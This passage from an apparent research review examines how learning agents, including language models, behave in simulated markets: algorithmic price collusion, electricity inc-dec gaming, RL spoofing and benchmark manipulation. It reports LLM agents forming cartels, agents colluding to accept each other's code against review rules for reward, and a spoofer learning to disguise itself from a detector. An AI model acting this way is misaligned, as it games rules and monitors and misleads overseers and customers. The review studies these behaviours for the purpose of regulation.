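A rule that depends on past behaviour can protect a seller from retaliation. Suppose a seller who undercuts stays on display for a set number of rounds, even if its rival then charges less. At a discount factor of 0.95, undercutting pays if the protection lasts at least 14 rounds, including the first. The platform would then favour one seller over a cheaper one, which is the non-neutral treatment that Johnson and colleagues describe. The calculation assumes that sellers can work this out, and learning agents might respond differently.

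### Do the results carry over?

Information has opposite effects in these experiments, depending on how agents use it. Bidders in the first-price auction used it to value bids they hadn't made, which made them more competitive. In the quiet trading market, traders used the last price as memory, which allowed them to collude. Zai and Berry (2026), in *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, similarly found that simulated wireless companies chose the lowest available price when they could not remember earlier prices, and charged more when they had longer memories. A rule about what information to publish is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing what programs the participants use.

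Whether firms choose prices or quantities also matters, but the effect varies between studies. In a version of Zai and Berry's market without congestion, agents that chose quantities ended at a price of 0.33, the Nash level for quantity competition. Agents that chose prices ended at about 0.24, roughly halfway between the Nash price of 0 for price competition and the collusive price of 0.50. Price competition therefore scored much worse on the collusion index, but buyers paid less under it. Waltman and Kaymak's quantity-setting firms, unlike Zai and Berry's, held output well below the Nash level at a high learning rate.

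High prices are not always harmful in the wireless market, because each additional customer slows the service for everyone. When only the companies sharing a band competed, the learning agents set prices that were above the competitive level but still fairly low, and total welfare under competition was 0.886 times what the agents achieved.

The same learning rule can behave differently in different markets. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained Q-learning agents in a pricing game and a trading market. In the pricing game, when one seller cut its price, the rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large. In the trading market, the rival didn't react to a larger order, and placing one was profitable. Even with little noise, the rival's response was too weak to deter larger orders. This need not contradict Dou and colleagues, who also found no working punishments when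 there were few information-insensitive investors. The trading market that Tran and Yu describe has none.

The first-price auction result has similar limits. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) attributes the low revenue to specific implementations of Q-learning in which the bidders are alike. Banchio and Skrzypacz themselves leave open what happens when bidders have different values or use different algorithms.

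Some effects are easier to transfer because a regulator can calculate them from the market's rules and network. Sellers who split customers when they tie can keep a margin of two price steps whatever program they use, and a generator behind a congested line can raise its price without learning anything about its rivals. To predict whether a particular auction will end at 0.24 or 0.95, the regulator would also need to know how the bidders' programs learn.

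## Do learning agents find and exploit flaws in the rules?

Suppose a program that bids for a generating company earns 2,000 in a day. It may have run a cheap plant when demand was high, which is ordinary profit-seeking. It may have sold power that the grid could not carry and bought it back more cheaply, exploiting an unintended gap in the market's rules. Or it may have placed orders to mislead other traders, which is manipulation under the law. A Q-learning agent would update its table in the same way in all three cases, because the reward is the same.

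An agent that seeks only profit has no reason to avoid exploiting a flaw in the rules. Some researchers test a proposed rule by training agents under it to see whether they find a way around it.

### A rule against local market power

Yu, Liu and Price (2010), in *Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method*, cite the California energy crisis of 2000–2001 as a warning about untested market rules. Price worked for California's grid operator, and the study tested the operator's proposed limit on the local market power that congested transmission lines create.

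The grid model has 225 buses and uses hourly demand from May to October 2004. Inside California, 23 thermal generators are Q-learning agents. Each day, an agent sees the forecast demand for its area and the price on the last similar day. It then chooses how far above cost to bid, from 0% to 16%, and what to charge for reserve capacity.

Under the proposed rule, the operator clears the market twice as a test before the real auction. In the first run, it enforces only the grid limits that have enough competing generators behind them. In the second, it enforces all of them. If a plant has to produce more in the second run, congestion has probably given it market power, so the operator caps the plant's bid in the real auction at 10% above cost.

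Yu and colleagues compared the results with a market in which everyone bids at cost, averaging over 15 runs.

| Change from bidding at cost | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments to generators | +9.7% | +2% |
| Total cost of generation | +1.5% | +0.5% |
| Profit of the largest unit | +47.9% | No gain, sometimes a loss |

The 9.7% rise in payments depends partly on the model's limit on bids. Agents could bid at most 16% above cost, so the rise was more than half of the approximate maximum.

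The paper describes the agents as exploiting flaws in the market, but most of what they did was ordinary profit-seeking by generators that customers had to buy from. It also describes two large generators, which owned 64% of the capacity in their area, as colluding implicitly. In one run, on a day of high demand, they favoured markups of 12% and 8% without the rule and 8% and 4% with it. But generators that large could gain from high markups without coordinating, and the researchers did not test whether either would have punished the other for bidding less.

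With the same learning rule, generators learned to bid close to cost when they belonged to a utility that needed more electricity than it produced. If a utility produces 100 units and needs 200, each increase of 1 in the price earns it 100 more and costs it 200 more.

The agents could respond to the rule only by changing their markups and reserve prices. Yu and colleagues did not let them hold back capacity, and they left out traders who own no plants. The experiment therefore supports using the rule against overpriced bids, but does not test other ways around it. The agents also had only 184 daily auctions to learn from.

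### Selling power that the grid cannot carry

European electricity markets offer a clearer example of an unintended gap. Most countries there have a single day-ahead price, set by an auction that ignores congestion inside the country, so a region can sell more power than its lines can carry away. The grid operator corrects this afterwards through redispatch, buying extra power beyond the bottleneck and letting plants in the oversupplied region buy back what they sold, usually at a lower price. The increase-decrease (inc-dec) game is arbitrage between the day-ahead and redispatch markets.

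Suppose the day-ahead price is 50 and a region already sells more power than its lines can carry. The grid operator has to turn down some plants that cost 30 per unit to run, and the buyback price is 30. Another plant in the region costs 60 per unit to run, so it should not run. But if it sells 100 units at 50 and buys them back at 30, it earns 2,000 without producing any power.

The operator must replace those 100 units with power from beyond the bottleneck, which costs 70 per unit. It receives 3,000 from the old plant and pays 7,000 for the replacement, so its costs rise by 4,000. Half of that goes to the old plant and half to the generators beyond the bottleneck, which sell power at 70 that they would otherwise have sold at 50.

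*The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it* (Holmberg, 2024) stresses that the strategy does not require market power. The old plant in its example takes both prices as given. A producer with local market power can make the game more profitable by pushing the buyback price down, and Holmberg cites researchers who think the problem would be much smaller in practice without local market power. Consumers can also play the game. In a region that is short of electricity, a flexible consumer can buy more than it needs day-ahead and sell the surplus back at a higher price.

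EU countries spent about €5.2 billion in 2022 on redispatch and similar operations, up from €3.1 billion in 2020, and Germany accounted for more than half of the 2022 total. These figures include congestion costs that would exist without gaming, so they do not measure the cost of gaming.

*Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (Van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of local electricity markets, by Ye and others and by Zhang and others, in which agents learned inc-dec gaming without knowing their rivals' costs or the details of the grid. Most other models of the game assume that the strategic bidder has this information, so a regulator relying on them might conclude that the game is too difficult for real participants.

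### Why a learner can miss the game

The results were less reliable in Zobernig, Tolstrup and colleagues' *Model design for the analysis of market-based redispatch*. They used DDPG, the two-network method used in the generator duopoly, to train agents to act as gas and wind producers in a day-ahead market followed by redispatch. The agents sometimes did worse than simple programs that always offered their full capacity at cost.

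DDPG may move away from the profitable strategy because it makes small adjustments to a bid in whichever direction seems to raise profit, and the first steps towards the strategy can lose money. An agent may profit by offering more power at a lower price, but only if this adds to the congestion. Until its offers are large enough to do so, it earns less than an honest bidder.

Uncertainty about congestion can also keep a learner from finding the game. If the lines have room, the old plant in the example has to run and loses 10 per unit. Selling is therefore profitable on average only if the lines are full more than a third of the time. If they are full a quarter of the time, a plant that sells in every hour loses 2.5 per unit on average, so a learner that cannot tell the hours apart would stop selling. A learner with a perfect forecast would sell only in the congested hours and earn 20 per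 unit.

Zobernig and colleagues made the strategy easier to find by training each agent's behaviour in the two markets separately, while still rewarding the agent for its combined profit. This is reasonable when looking for gaming, but it means that whether the simulation reveals the flaw depends on the learner's design.

Van der Holst and colleagues tested a remedy for gaming without using learning agents. In their model, a Dutch grid operator can decide on the day before delivery to restrict the connection of an electric vehicle charging company. This cut redispatch costs by as much as 25% in some cases, with little effect on the company's profit. The saving depends on how often the operator may use the restriction and how well it anticipates the gaming. Because the model assumes that each side knows the other's aims and data exactly, the researchers treat their results as upper bounds.

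### An agent that learned to spoof

Spoofing is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade on them, often to create a false impression of supply or demand. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) was an early study that modelled it with reinforcement learning. According to *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), studies of this kind defined the manipulative actions in advance and examined only when an agent would choose them.

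*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulated a stock market with 500 traders who bid at random around a private value, 500 who compared the price with their own estimate, and 10 fast traders who predicted prices from the orders on display. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its behaviour to train a detector, a neural network that scores a sequence of orders between 0 and 1. Byrd then replaced the hand-written program with a Q-learning agent rewarded for trading profit.

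| Trading program | Average daily profit | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner that could not cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learner whose reward shrank as the score rose | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Learner steered towards low-scoring actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted learner came to behave much like the spoofing program without being told to spoof. But Byrd had chosen its possible actions and checked beforehand that a fixed rule could use them to spoof at a profit. The agent learned to combine those actions, and a learner with a different set might never have found the strategy.

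The last two rows show the effect of using the detector during training. Both versions reduced the score by about 90% or more and kept roughly a third of the profit. Byrd concludes that the agents remained profitable without learning to spoof.

That conclusion may be too generous. The guided agents still earned around 40 times as much as the honest strategy, and the fast traders lost about 47 times as much to the market as they did alongside the learner that could not cancel orders. The guided agents may have found a legitimate strategy that the simpler programs could not carry out, or forms of manipulation that the detector did not recognise. We cannot tell which from the scores, because the same detector guided the training and judged the result. Byrd accepts that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

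### Losing money in one market to gain in another

A financial benchmark is a reference value, such as an average of recent trading prices, that determines payments under other contracts. A trader who holds such contracts may gain by moving the benchmark even if the trades that move it lose money.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market of zero-intelligence traders and one trader who could profit by manipulating a benchmark. The manipulator used either simple random strategies or strategies learned with deep reinforcement learning. Manipulation reduced the gains from trade in the market, including the manipulator's own. But the manipulator gained more from the benchmark than the market lost, so the combined gains of everyone trading rose.

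That total leaves out the people on the other side of the benchmark contracts, who lose when the manipulator gains, so a simulation that counted only its own participants would make manipulation look beneficial. Trading records alone may also not be enough to explain an agent's behaviour, because an observer who did not know about the outside contracts would see a trader that keeps losing money and might blame poor learning.

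### Can a learner find manipulation that models miss?

Tsaknaki and colleagues asked whether a learner can find profitable ways to manipulate the price more efficiently than a trader who first estimates how the market works. Their trader must begin and end with no shares, so any expected profit comes from the effect of its own trades on the price. In their market, large trades move the price less than in proportion to their size, which makes such a profit possible.

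The study compared three approaches. An optimiser received the exact market model. A second trader knew the form of the model but had to estimate its parameters from 5,000 simulated large orders. A DDPG agent received no model and trained for 500 episodes. The table gives average profits over 1,000 tests, in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of cash. The second trader's profits are averaged over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

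| Volatility | Exact model | Estimated model | DDPG agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 48 | −4,082 | 11 |
| 0.0030 | 25 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.0020 | 23 | 13 | 5 |

At the two lower volatilities, the DDPG agent reliably made a profit, but only about a fifth of what the exact model earned. At medium volatility it did better than the estimated model, despite having much less data. When the second trader had only 500 orders to learn from, it lost money at every volatility.

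The top row is the most relevant to real trading, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based its volatility on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. At that volatility, even the exact model's profit was not distinguishable from zero. The manipulation worked reliably only when volatility was at most a fifth as high.

The agent's apparent discovery may also come partly from its reward. The formula rewarded it for buying at each step, and it learned to buy until the end, when it had to sell everything. When the researchers reversed the sign, it learned to sell first, and they note that this direction follows from the formula. The agent may have been taking the largest immediate reward, and its profit over the whole period may have come from the rule that it must finish with no shares. Rewarding it only for its final cash would better test whether it had learned how its trades affect prices.

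### Speculators and trend-followers

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes Wharton School simulations in which several learning speculators manipulate a market together. The simulations have the same co-authors as the earlier study of informed traders who learned to hold back their orders, but the new market also contains trend-followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. When an asset's value increases, the speculators push the price beyond the new value and then sell as it returns, profiting from the trend-followers.

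Basic Q-learning agents did not learn this pattern. It appeared when the researchers added a planning component that lets agents anticipate how current trades will affect later opportunities. The agents did not communicate.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives two reasons why coordinating to create a bubble should be difficult for speculators. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator is tempted to abandon the plan. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who did not take part. The simulated speculators overcame both problems with strategies that respond to past prices, and they converged on creating bubbles when trend-following was strong.

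The learning speculators exploit traders whose behaviour the modeller has fixed, so the size of the effect outside the simulation depends on how many real investors follow trends and whether they continue after losing money. The fast traders in Byrd's market also had fixed behaviour. They lost about $757,000 a day on average alongside the unrestricted spoofer and kept trading in the same way, whereas a real firm would probably have changed its software or stopped trading.

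### Are learners good stress tests?

A learning agent explores a simulator, which may have flaws that the real market lacks. *ABIDES-Gym* (2021), which builds training environments on the simulator that Byrd also used, reports an agent that learned to carry out a large order cheaply. Its rewards occasionally jumped, which the paper attributes to rare, unrealistic behaviour in the simulated market. This agent was not looking for loopholes, and one that was would have more reason to return to such moments.

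Goldstein is less worried about whether results carry over to real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory, but Goldstein argues that AI agents are unlikely to, because they do not distinguish it from a real market. This is persuasive for a Q-table, but it covers only the agents' behavior. If the real market responds differently to their trades, the same program will earn different rewards and learn something else. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) acknowledges that it can be hard to show rigorously that a simulated market is an adequate substitute.

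The best way to check a strategy that a learning agent finds is to work out, without the agent, why it is profitable. This is easy for the inc-dec game, because anyone can calculate the profit from two prices and a congested line, both of which arise under the rules of actual markets. Profits from moving share prices are harder to confirm because they depend on an assumed formula for how trades affect prices. A regulator would need evidence that the formula holds in the relevant market before changing a rule based on such a result.

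A failed search for flaws is weaker evidence than a successful one. The learner may have explored too little, lacked the necessary actions or, like the DDPG agents in the redispatch market, abandoned a strategy because its first steps lost money. Researchers can estimate how much a failure means by planting a known flaw and counting how often the learner finds it. In the price-manipulation study, which works like such a test, the DDPG agent gave no reliable sign at realistic volatility of an opportunity that the researchers knew existed. Even a high success rate on planted flaws is little evidence about flaws that require actions the learner does not have.

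A remedy that stops the current agents may fail once they learn again. Byrd cites work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent trained against a detector learned to disguise its activity as market making. The generators in the California experiment learned with the rule already in force, which guarded against this problem.

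## Do people, firms and today's AI agents behave like the simulated learners?

A regulator who tests a rule on learning agents assumes that real participants would respond to it similarly. The evidence on this assumption comes from laboratory markets with human sellers, the prices that companies charge, and experiments in which language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude set prices.

### People in the same games as Q-learning agents

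Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with Q-learning agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. The Q-learning agents tended to cooperate less than the people, particularly when cooperation was risky or when no threat could make it worthwhile. The agents also often used different strategies from the people.

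The two-price game used earlier to explain out-of-date estimates shows what "risky" can mean. Two sellers who both charge high earn 3 each, and one who undercuts earns 4. A trigger strategy is an equilibrium of this game when the discount factor is at least 1/3. But a seller using it earns nothing in the first round if the rival always charges low. If the seller thinks such a rival is as likely as another trigger player, the trigger strategy is the better choice only when the discount factor is at least 1/2. Between 1/3 and 1/2, high prices can last, but trying for them is risky.

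People took this kind of gamble more often than the Q-learning agents did. Waltman and Kaymak defended Q-learning partly because it reproduces people's tendency to hold output down. That broad similarity still holds, but people and Q-learning agents cooperate under different conditions. A regulator who used Q-learning agents to model people might conclude that a rule had ended coordination by making it riskier, when people would have kept coordinating.

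People also learn much faster than the simulated learners. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) paired 40 people with an algorithm in a market where firms choose quantities. Within about 300 rounds, the median person had cut output almost to the fully collusive level, and it stayed there. Q-learning sellers in the logit market, with mid-range settings, needed 850,000 rounds to settle. The comparison somewhat overstates how fast people learn, because the paper describes its algorithm as extorting cooperation from them, and a rival that pushes steadily in one direction is easier to learn from than another beginner. Even so, a gap of nearly 3,000 times is too large for the rival alone to explain.

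### When people and algorithms share a market

In two-firm laboratory markets, replacing human sellers with algorithms left prices the same or raised them. With three firms, they weakened competition only when most firms used an algorithm and the human sellers were inexperienced.

Normann and Sternberg (2022) used a simpler algorithm that did not learn. It followed a version of tit-for-tat, which copies what the other players did in the previous round. In three-firm markets where one firm used this rule, prices were significantly higher than in markets with only people. Telling participants that an algorithm was present did not significantly change prices, although people seemed to think of algorithms as more disruptive. An earlier version of the paper (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) also covers four-firm markets, where the algorithm had no significant effect.

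The firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals, probably because the algorithm copies last round's prices. It never undercuts first, so whenever a rival starts a price cut, that rival takes customers from it for a round. But since prices were higher for everybody, the firm may still have earned more than it would have in a market of people only.

These results concern programs that nobody can overrule. In most simulations, two programs play each other without interruption until they settle, and no manager decides each week whether to trust them. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), some people could hand their pricing to a collusive algorithm, and others received its recommendations. Both groups ended with lower prices than people who priced entirely on their own.

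Trial-and-error learning is therefore a loose description of how people behave. People adjust to what is profitable and together hold output down. But they learn to do so in hundreds of rounds, cooperate in situations where Q-learning agents do not, and change their behaviour when they are given the option of letting a machine take over.

### Working out what advertisers want from what they bid

Some researchers assume only that participants end up with low regret, meaning that no single fixed action would have earned them much more. This assumption is much weaker than assuming Q-learning, and weak enough to test on real bidding data.

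Search engines sell advertising slots by auction. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it, but an outside researcher sees only the bids. Researchers have traditionally inferred the value of a click by assuming that the bidders are at a Nash equilibrium. In 2015 Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos proposed assuming only that each advertiser's regret is small, and applied the method to data from Microsoft's search auctions.

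Suppose the auction records show what an advertiser's actual bids achieved over a month and what two fixed bids would have achieved instead.

| | Clicks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 100 | 100 |
| A lower fixed bid | 60 | 36 |
| A higher fixed bid | 140 | 180 |

The higher bid would have brought 40 more clicks and cost 80 more. The lower bid would have saved 64 and lost 40 clicks. If the advertiser has no regret about forgoing either bid, a click is worth between 1.60 and 2 to it. If the researcher allows a total regret of 8 over the month, the range widens to between 1.40 and 2.20.

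Sometimes no value per click is consistent with zero regret. If the lower bid would have cost only 12, a click would have to be worth at least 2.20 to justify the actual bids, but the upper limit is 2. The smallest regret consistent with the data is then 4, at a value of 2.10. The regret audit for pricing programs uses the same kind of inequality, with the seller's cost as the unknown.

Noam Nisan and Gali Noti tested the method in 2017 with an experimental ad auction. They had assigned the players' values themselves, so they could check the estimates, which were at least as accurate as those from the equilibrium method. But only the players with high values kept their regret low, while players with low values bid significantly too much.

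Regret measures how well a bidder did, not how it chose its bids. An advertiser that chose a good bid on its first day and never changed it would have low regret, though it had learned nothing during the month. So these results support the general theorems about no-regret play, at least for some bidders, but not any particular learning rule. The players who overbid do not fit even the weaker assumption of no regret.

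### Companies that use pricing software

According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), there is substantial evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in real markets. Much of it comes from three studies of very different markets.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied petrol stations in Germany. They did not know which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices more often. Where only two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. A 2020 working paper put the increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after both had adopted.

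A theory of tacit collusion predicts this contrast, since one program cannot keep prices high by itself. The delay also looks like two programs slowly learning about each other. But if both stations bought the software from the same supplier, their price tests might have moved together, and in the logit example, sellers whose tests are perfectly correlated settle at the monopoly price without any retaliation. Commercial pricing tools also let a company set minimum and maximum prices, so managers might have spent the year discovering that they could raise these limits. Prices would go up in either case, but the remedy would be different.

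Brown and MacKay studied sellers that can change prices at different speeds and found that unequal speed raises prices for everyone, even without learning. Suppose that in the two-seller logit market, one seller sets its price once a week and the other reprices every hour. The slow seller knows that the fast one will respond to whatever price it picks, so it prices higher than it would if both chose at the same time. Its best price is about 1.64, and the fast seller responds with about 1.55.

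| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed (Nash) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Unequal speed | 1.64 | 1.55 | 0.237 | 0.295 |

Both sellers earn more than at the Nash price, and the fast seller gains most. In German petrol, margins did not rise when a single station had fast software, though they should have if this were the full explanation. Perhaps the slower stations failed to notice that a program was following their prices, or perhaps something else happened when both stations adopted the software.

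Leon Musolff studied repricing software on Amazon and found patterns consistent with tacit collusion. Programs that undercut each other would eventually push the price down to cost, so some sellers' programs regularly raise it again, which encourages competitors to follow. The resulting price cycles resemble those that Klein's Q-learning agents ended up in. But a merchant can write "undercut by a cent, then return to the old price at night" as a fixed rule, and a simulation of trial-and-error learning would be the wrong model of a program that follows it.

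All of these studies infer behaviour from prices. A high margin can come from learned retaliation, a fixed rule, a difference in speed or a demand model that ignores competitors, and prices alone do not show which. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* reports that some cases suggest algorithmic collusion in real markets, but that researchers still dispute how large the threat is.

Hiring data offer similar evidence. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites a study by Adams and others in which AI jobs' share of all pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010. Markups also grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But a job advertisement doesn't show what the new employee's program will do, and a firm that expects its markups to grow may be more willing to hire.

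Managers also differ from each other. Fish and colleagues describe research by Han, Huffman and Liu, who asked managers about pricing and then looked at the prices they set. Managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Those with lower skills preferred to undercut competitors, overestimated how profitable this would be, and had more price wars and lower profits. A simulation in which every firm runs the same program with the same settings leaves out these differences.

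Trial-and-error learning by companies remains a hypothesis. Some companies probably use software that learns, but the field evidence would look much the same if hardly any did.

### Simulators fitted to market data

Researchers can also connect the models with real markets by adjusting a simulator until it produces realistic prices. Johann Lussange and others did this with a simulated stock market in which each agent learns to trade by reinforcement learning. They fitted it to shares on the London Stock Exchange from 2007 to 2018, and it reproduced several statistical features of the real prices, including correlations between price changes at different times.

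This shows that a market of learning agents can generate realistic prices, which earlier simulations could not be relied on to do. It is weak evidence that real traders learn this way, because very different agents can produce the same statistics. Gode and Sunder's random traders captured nearly all the gains from trade without learning anything, and Evans and colleagues matched laboratory prices by adjusting how rational their agents were. A fitted simulator also has many settings, each of which makes a good match easier to get.

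A stronger test would be to fit the simulator to data from before a rule change and compare its forecast with what happened afterwards. Regulators need the simulator only for such forecasts, because they already know the prices under the current rules.

### Language models arrive with knowledge

A large language model is a program trained first to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and then to give responses that people rate highly. Unlike a Q-learning seller, which begins with a table of numbers and no information about what a price is, a language model has already been trained on text about price wars, discounts and cartels.

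Fish and colleagues tested whether this lets programs reach high prices without long training. They used the logit duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, with GPT-4 in place of Q-learning. In each of 300 rounds, each model received its marginal cost, the last 100 rounds of prices, and its own sales and profits. It was not given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a program. It also received the notes it had written for itself in the previous round, because it otherwise remembered nothing between rounds.

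The main instruction was to maximise the user's profit in the long run. Fish and colleagues compared two endings to that instruction, in 21 runs each. The first repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to explore and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the Nash level. With the first ending, total profits were close to those of a monopolist, and prices sometimes went above the monopoly price.

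The mention of lower prices did not give the models new information. Models given the first instruction consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting usually sells more. Yet a sentence that a shop owner might consider harmless changed what the models focused on. The wording of instructions influences a market of language models much as the learning rate and exploration schedule influence a Q-learning simulation.

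Fish and colleagues then looked for the reasons behind the prices. The models' notes contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But a model's written reasons may be unrelated to its choices. To check, the researchers returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. They did this about 3,000 times, covering three sentences, 42 runs, both sellers and 12 rounds. The models set substantially higher prices than they had without the inserted sentence.

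This is better evidence of motive than we have for human sellers, because nobody can replace a human seller's plans. It is evidence that worrying about price wars raises prices, but it doesn't show that undercutting would have started a price war, or that the models had worked out whether undercutting would be profitable. The results were similar when firms used different algorithms, when demand was random, and with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

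### Four sellers, four different models

In most of these experiments, every seller uses the same program. Lee put four sellers into the logit market and varied which language models ran them. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each its company's cheapest, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the results below are averages over the last 50 rounds.

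| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT sellers' negative gain does not mean that they competed. Their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many buyers left.

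The opening prices show that these sellers relied little on trial and error. In every run, before seeing any results, every Gemini seller started at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and, in markets without GPT, usually stopped falling. The level they settled at depended heavily on the opening prices, so markets that included Gemini tended to end up with higher prices.

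In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, the sellers' opening price. Each seller earned about 0.034 per round, less than half the Nash profit. A seller that cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned about 0.54 in that round, sixteen times as much. Even if the other three had matched the cut immediately, it would have earned about 0.18. The models' notes nevertheless called this a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had any incentive to leave. The language models had stopped testing their theory of the market, which was plausible, but a Q-learning seller that was still exploring would soon have found a better price.

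Retaliation was also rare. After round 30, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. This let other sellers profit from the high price Gemini had helped establish. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek had a profit gain of 87% against Gemini's 59%. In these markets, the firm whose software raised the price was not the firm that gained most from it, and Lee points out that this makes it hard to assign legal responsibility by looking for either one.

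The effect of mixing models on the average price is less certain. Mixed markets had an average profit gain of 31%, compared with 40% for single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. The result for Gemini with GPT reversed between two batches of runs collected a day apart. Lee also expects the ranking of the models to go out of date, since companies replace them every few months.

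### Choosing quantities, and talking

Language models also hold back output when they choose quantities. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, let GPT-4 choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. In nine runs with two firms, investment stayed at 80% or more of its Nash level, but output fell to as little as half its Nash level. Average prices ranged from 10% to over 80% above the Nash price.

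With five firms of unequal size, prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash level. The four larger firms produced less than the competitive quantity, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its Nash quantity and earned more than twice its Nash profit. Prices fell almost to the Nash level when a simple program ran the two largest firms, always playing its best reply to the previous round's output.

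Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the models restricted output deliberately, but their two arguments do not settle the matter. The first is that GPT-4 could optimise, since it found the Nash quantity in all three runs against a rival whose output was fixed. However, the DDPG agents in the electricity auctions also did well against a fixed rival and badly against another learner, and their failure was not deliberate. The second is that firms switching to best replies at any point in the experiments would have reached the Nash equilibrium within a few rounds. This shows that the game is easy for a player who knows the profit formula, but the models did not know it.

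Most of these experiments prevent the sellers from communicating. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, removed that restriction in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). It placed three to eight agents in a price-competition game with identical wholesale costs and told each to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

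The agreement on minimum prices is a cartel, and we don't need a theory of learned punishments to explain it. The price matching is harder to interpret. Anthropic counts it as collusion, but two sellers who both charge close to cost would also match, and Anthropic does not report the prices or a competitive benchmark.

Anthropic's broader explanation is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. This does not always help them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where Anthropic's agents could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which reduced everyone's reward. Identical Q-learning or UCB programs can also end up making the same choices, but they do so because they share a learning rule and a history, whereas copies of a language model share knowledge before the game starts.

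### Cooperation that outlasts its reward

A Q-learning seller's tendency to charge high prices is largely specific to the partner it trained with. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. It had two agents check each other's code rather than trade in a market, which allowed much finer control.

After looking at a function, each agent must accept or reject the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has read the complete log of its partner's tests. The log is always too long for the 200-character channel, so the rules require both agents to reject. But an agent earns 10 points each time it correctly judges whether the work is good, and the work is usually good. Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents accept anyway.

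Pairs accepted each other's work twice only with the reward, and needed between three and seven episodes on average to do so. Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models and restarted each pair several times with a single change. The table shows how often both agents then accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
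| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for each acceptance, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and one agent's memory is wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops and both agents' memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the fifth row, the new agent always rejected, so the pair never colluded, but the agent that kept its memory still accepted between 56% and 99% of the time. If the reward continued, collusion usually returned, even when the new agent was a different model. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion appeared within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

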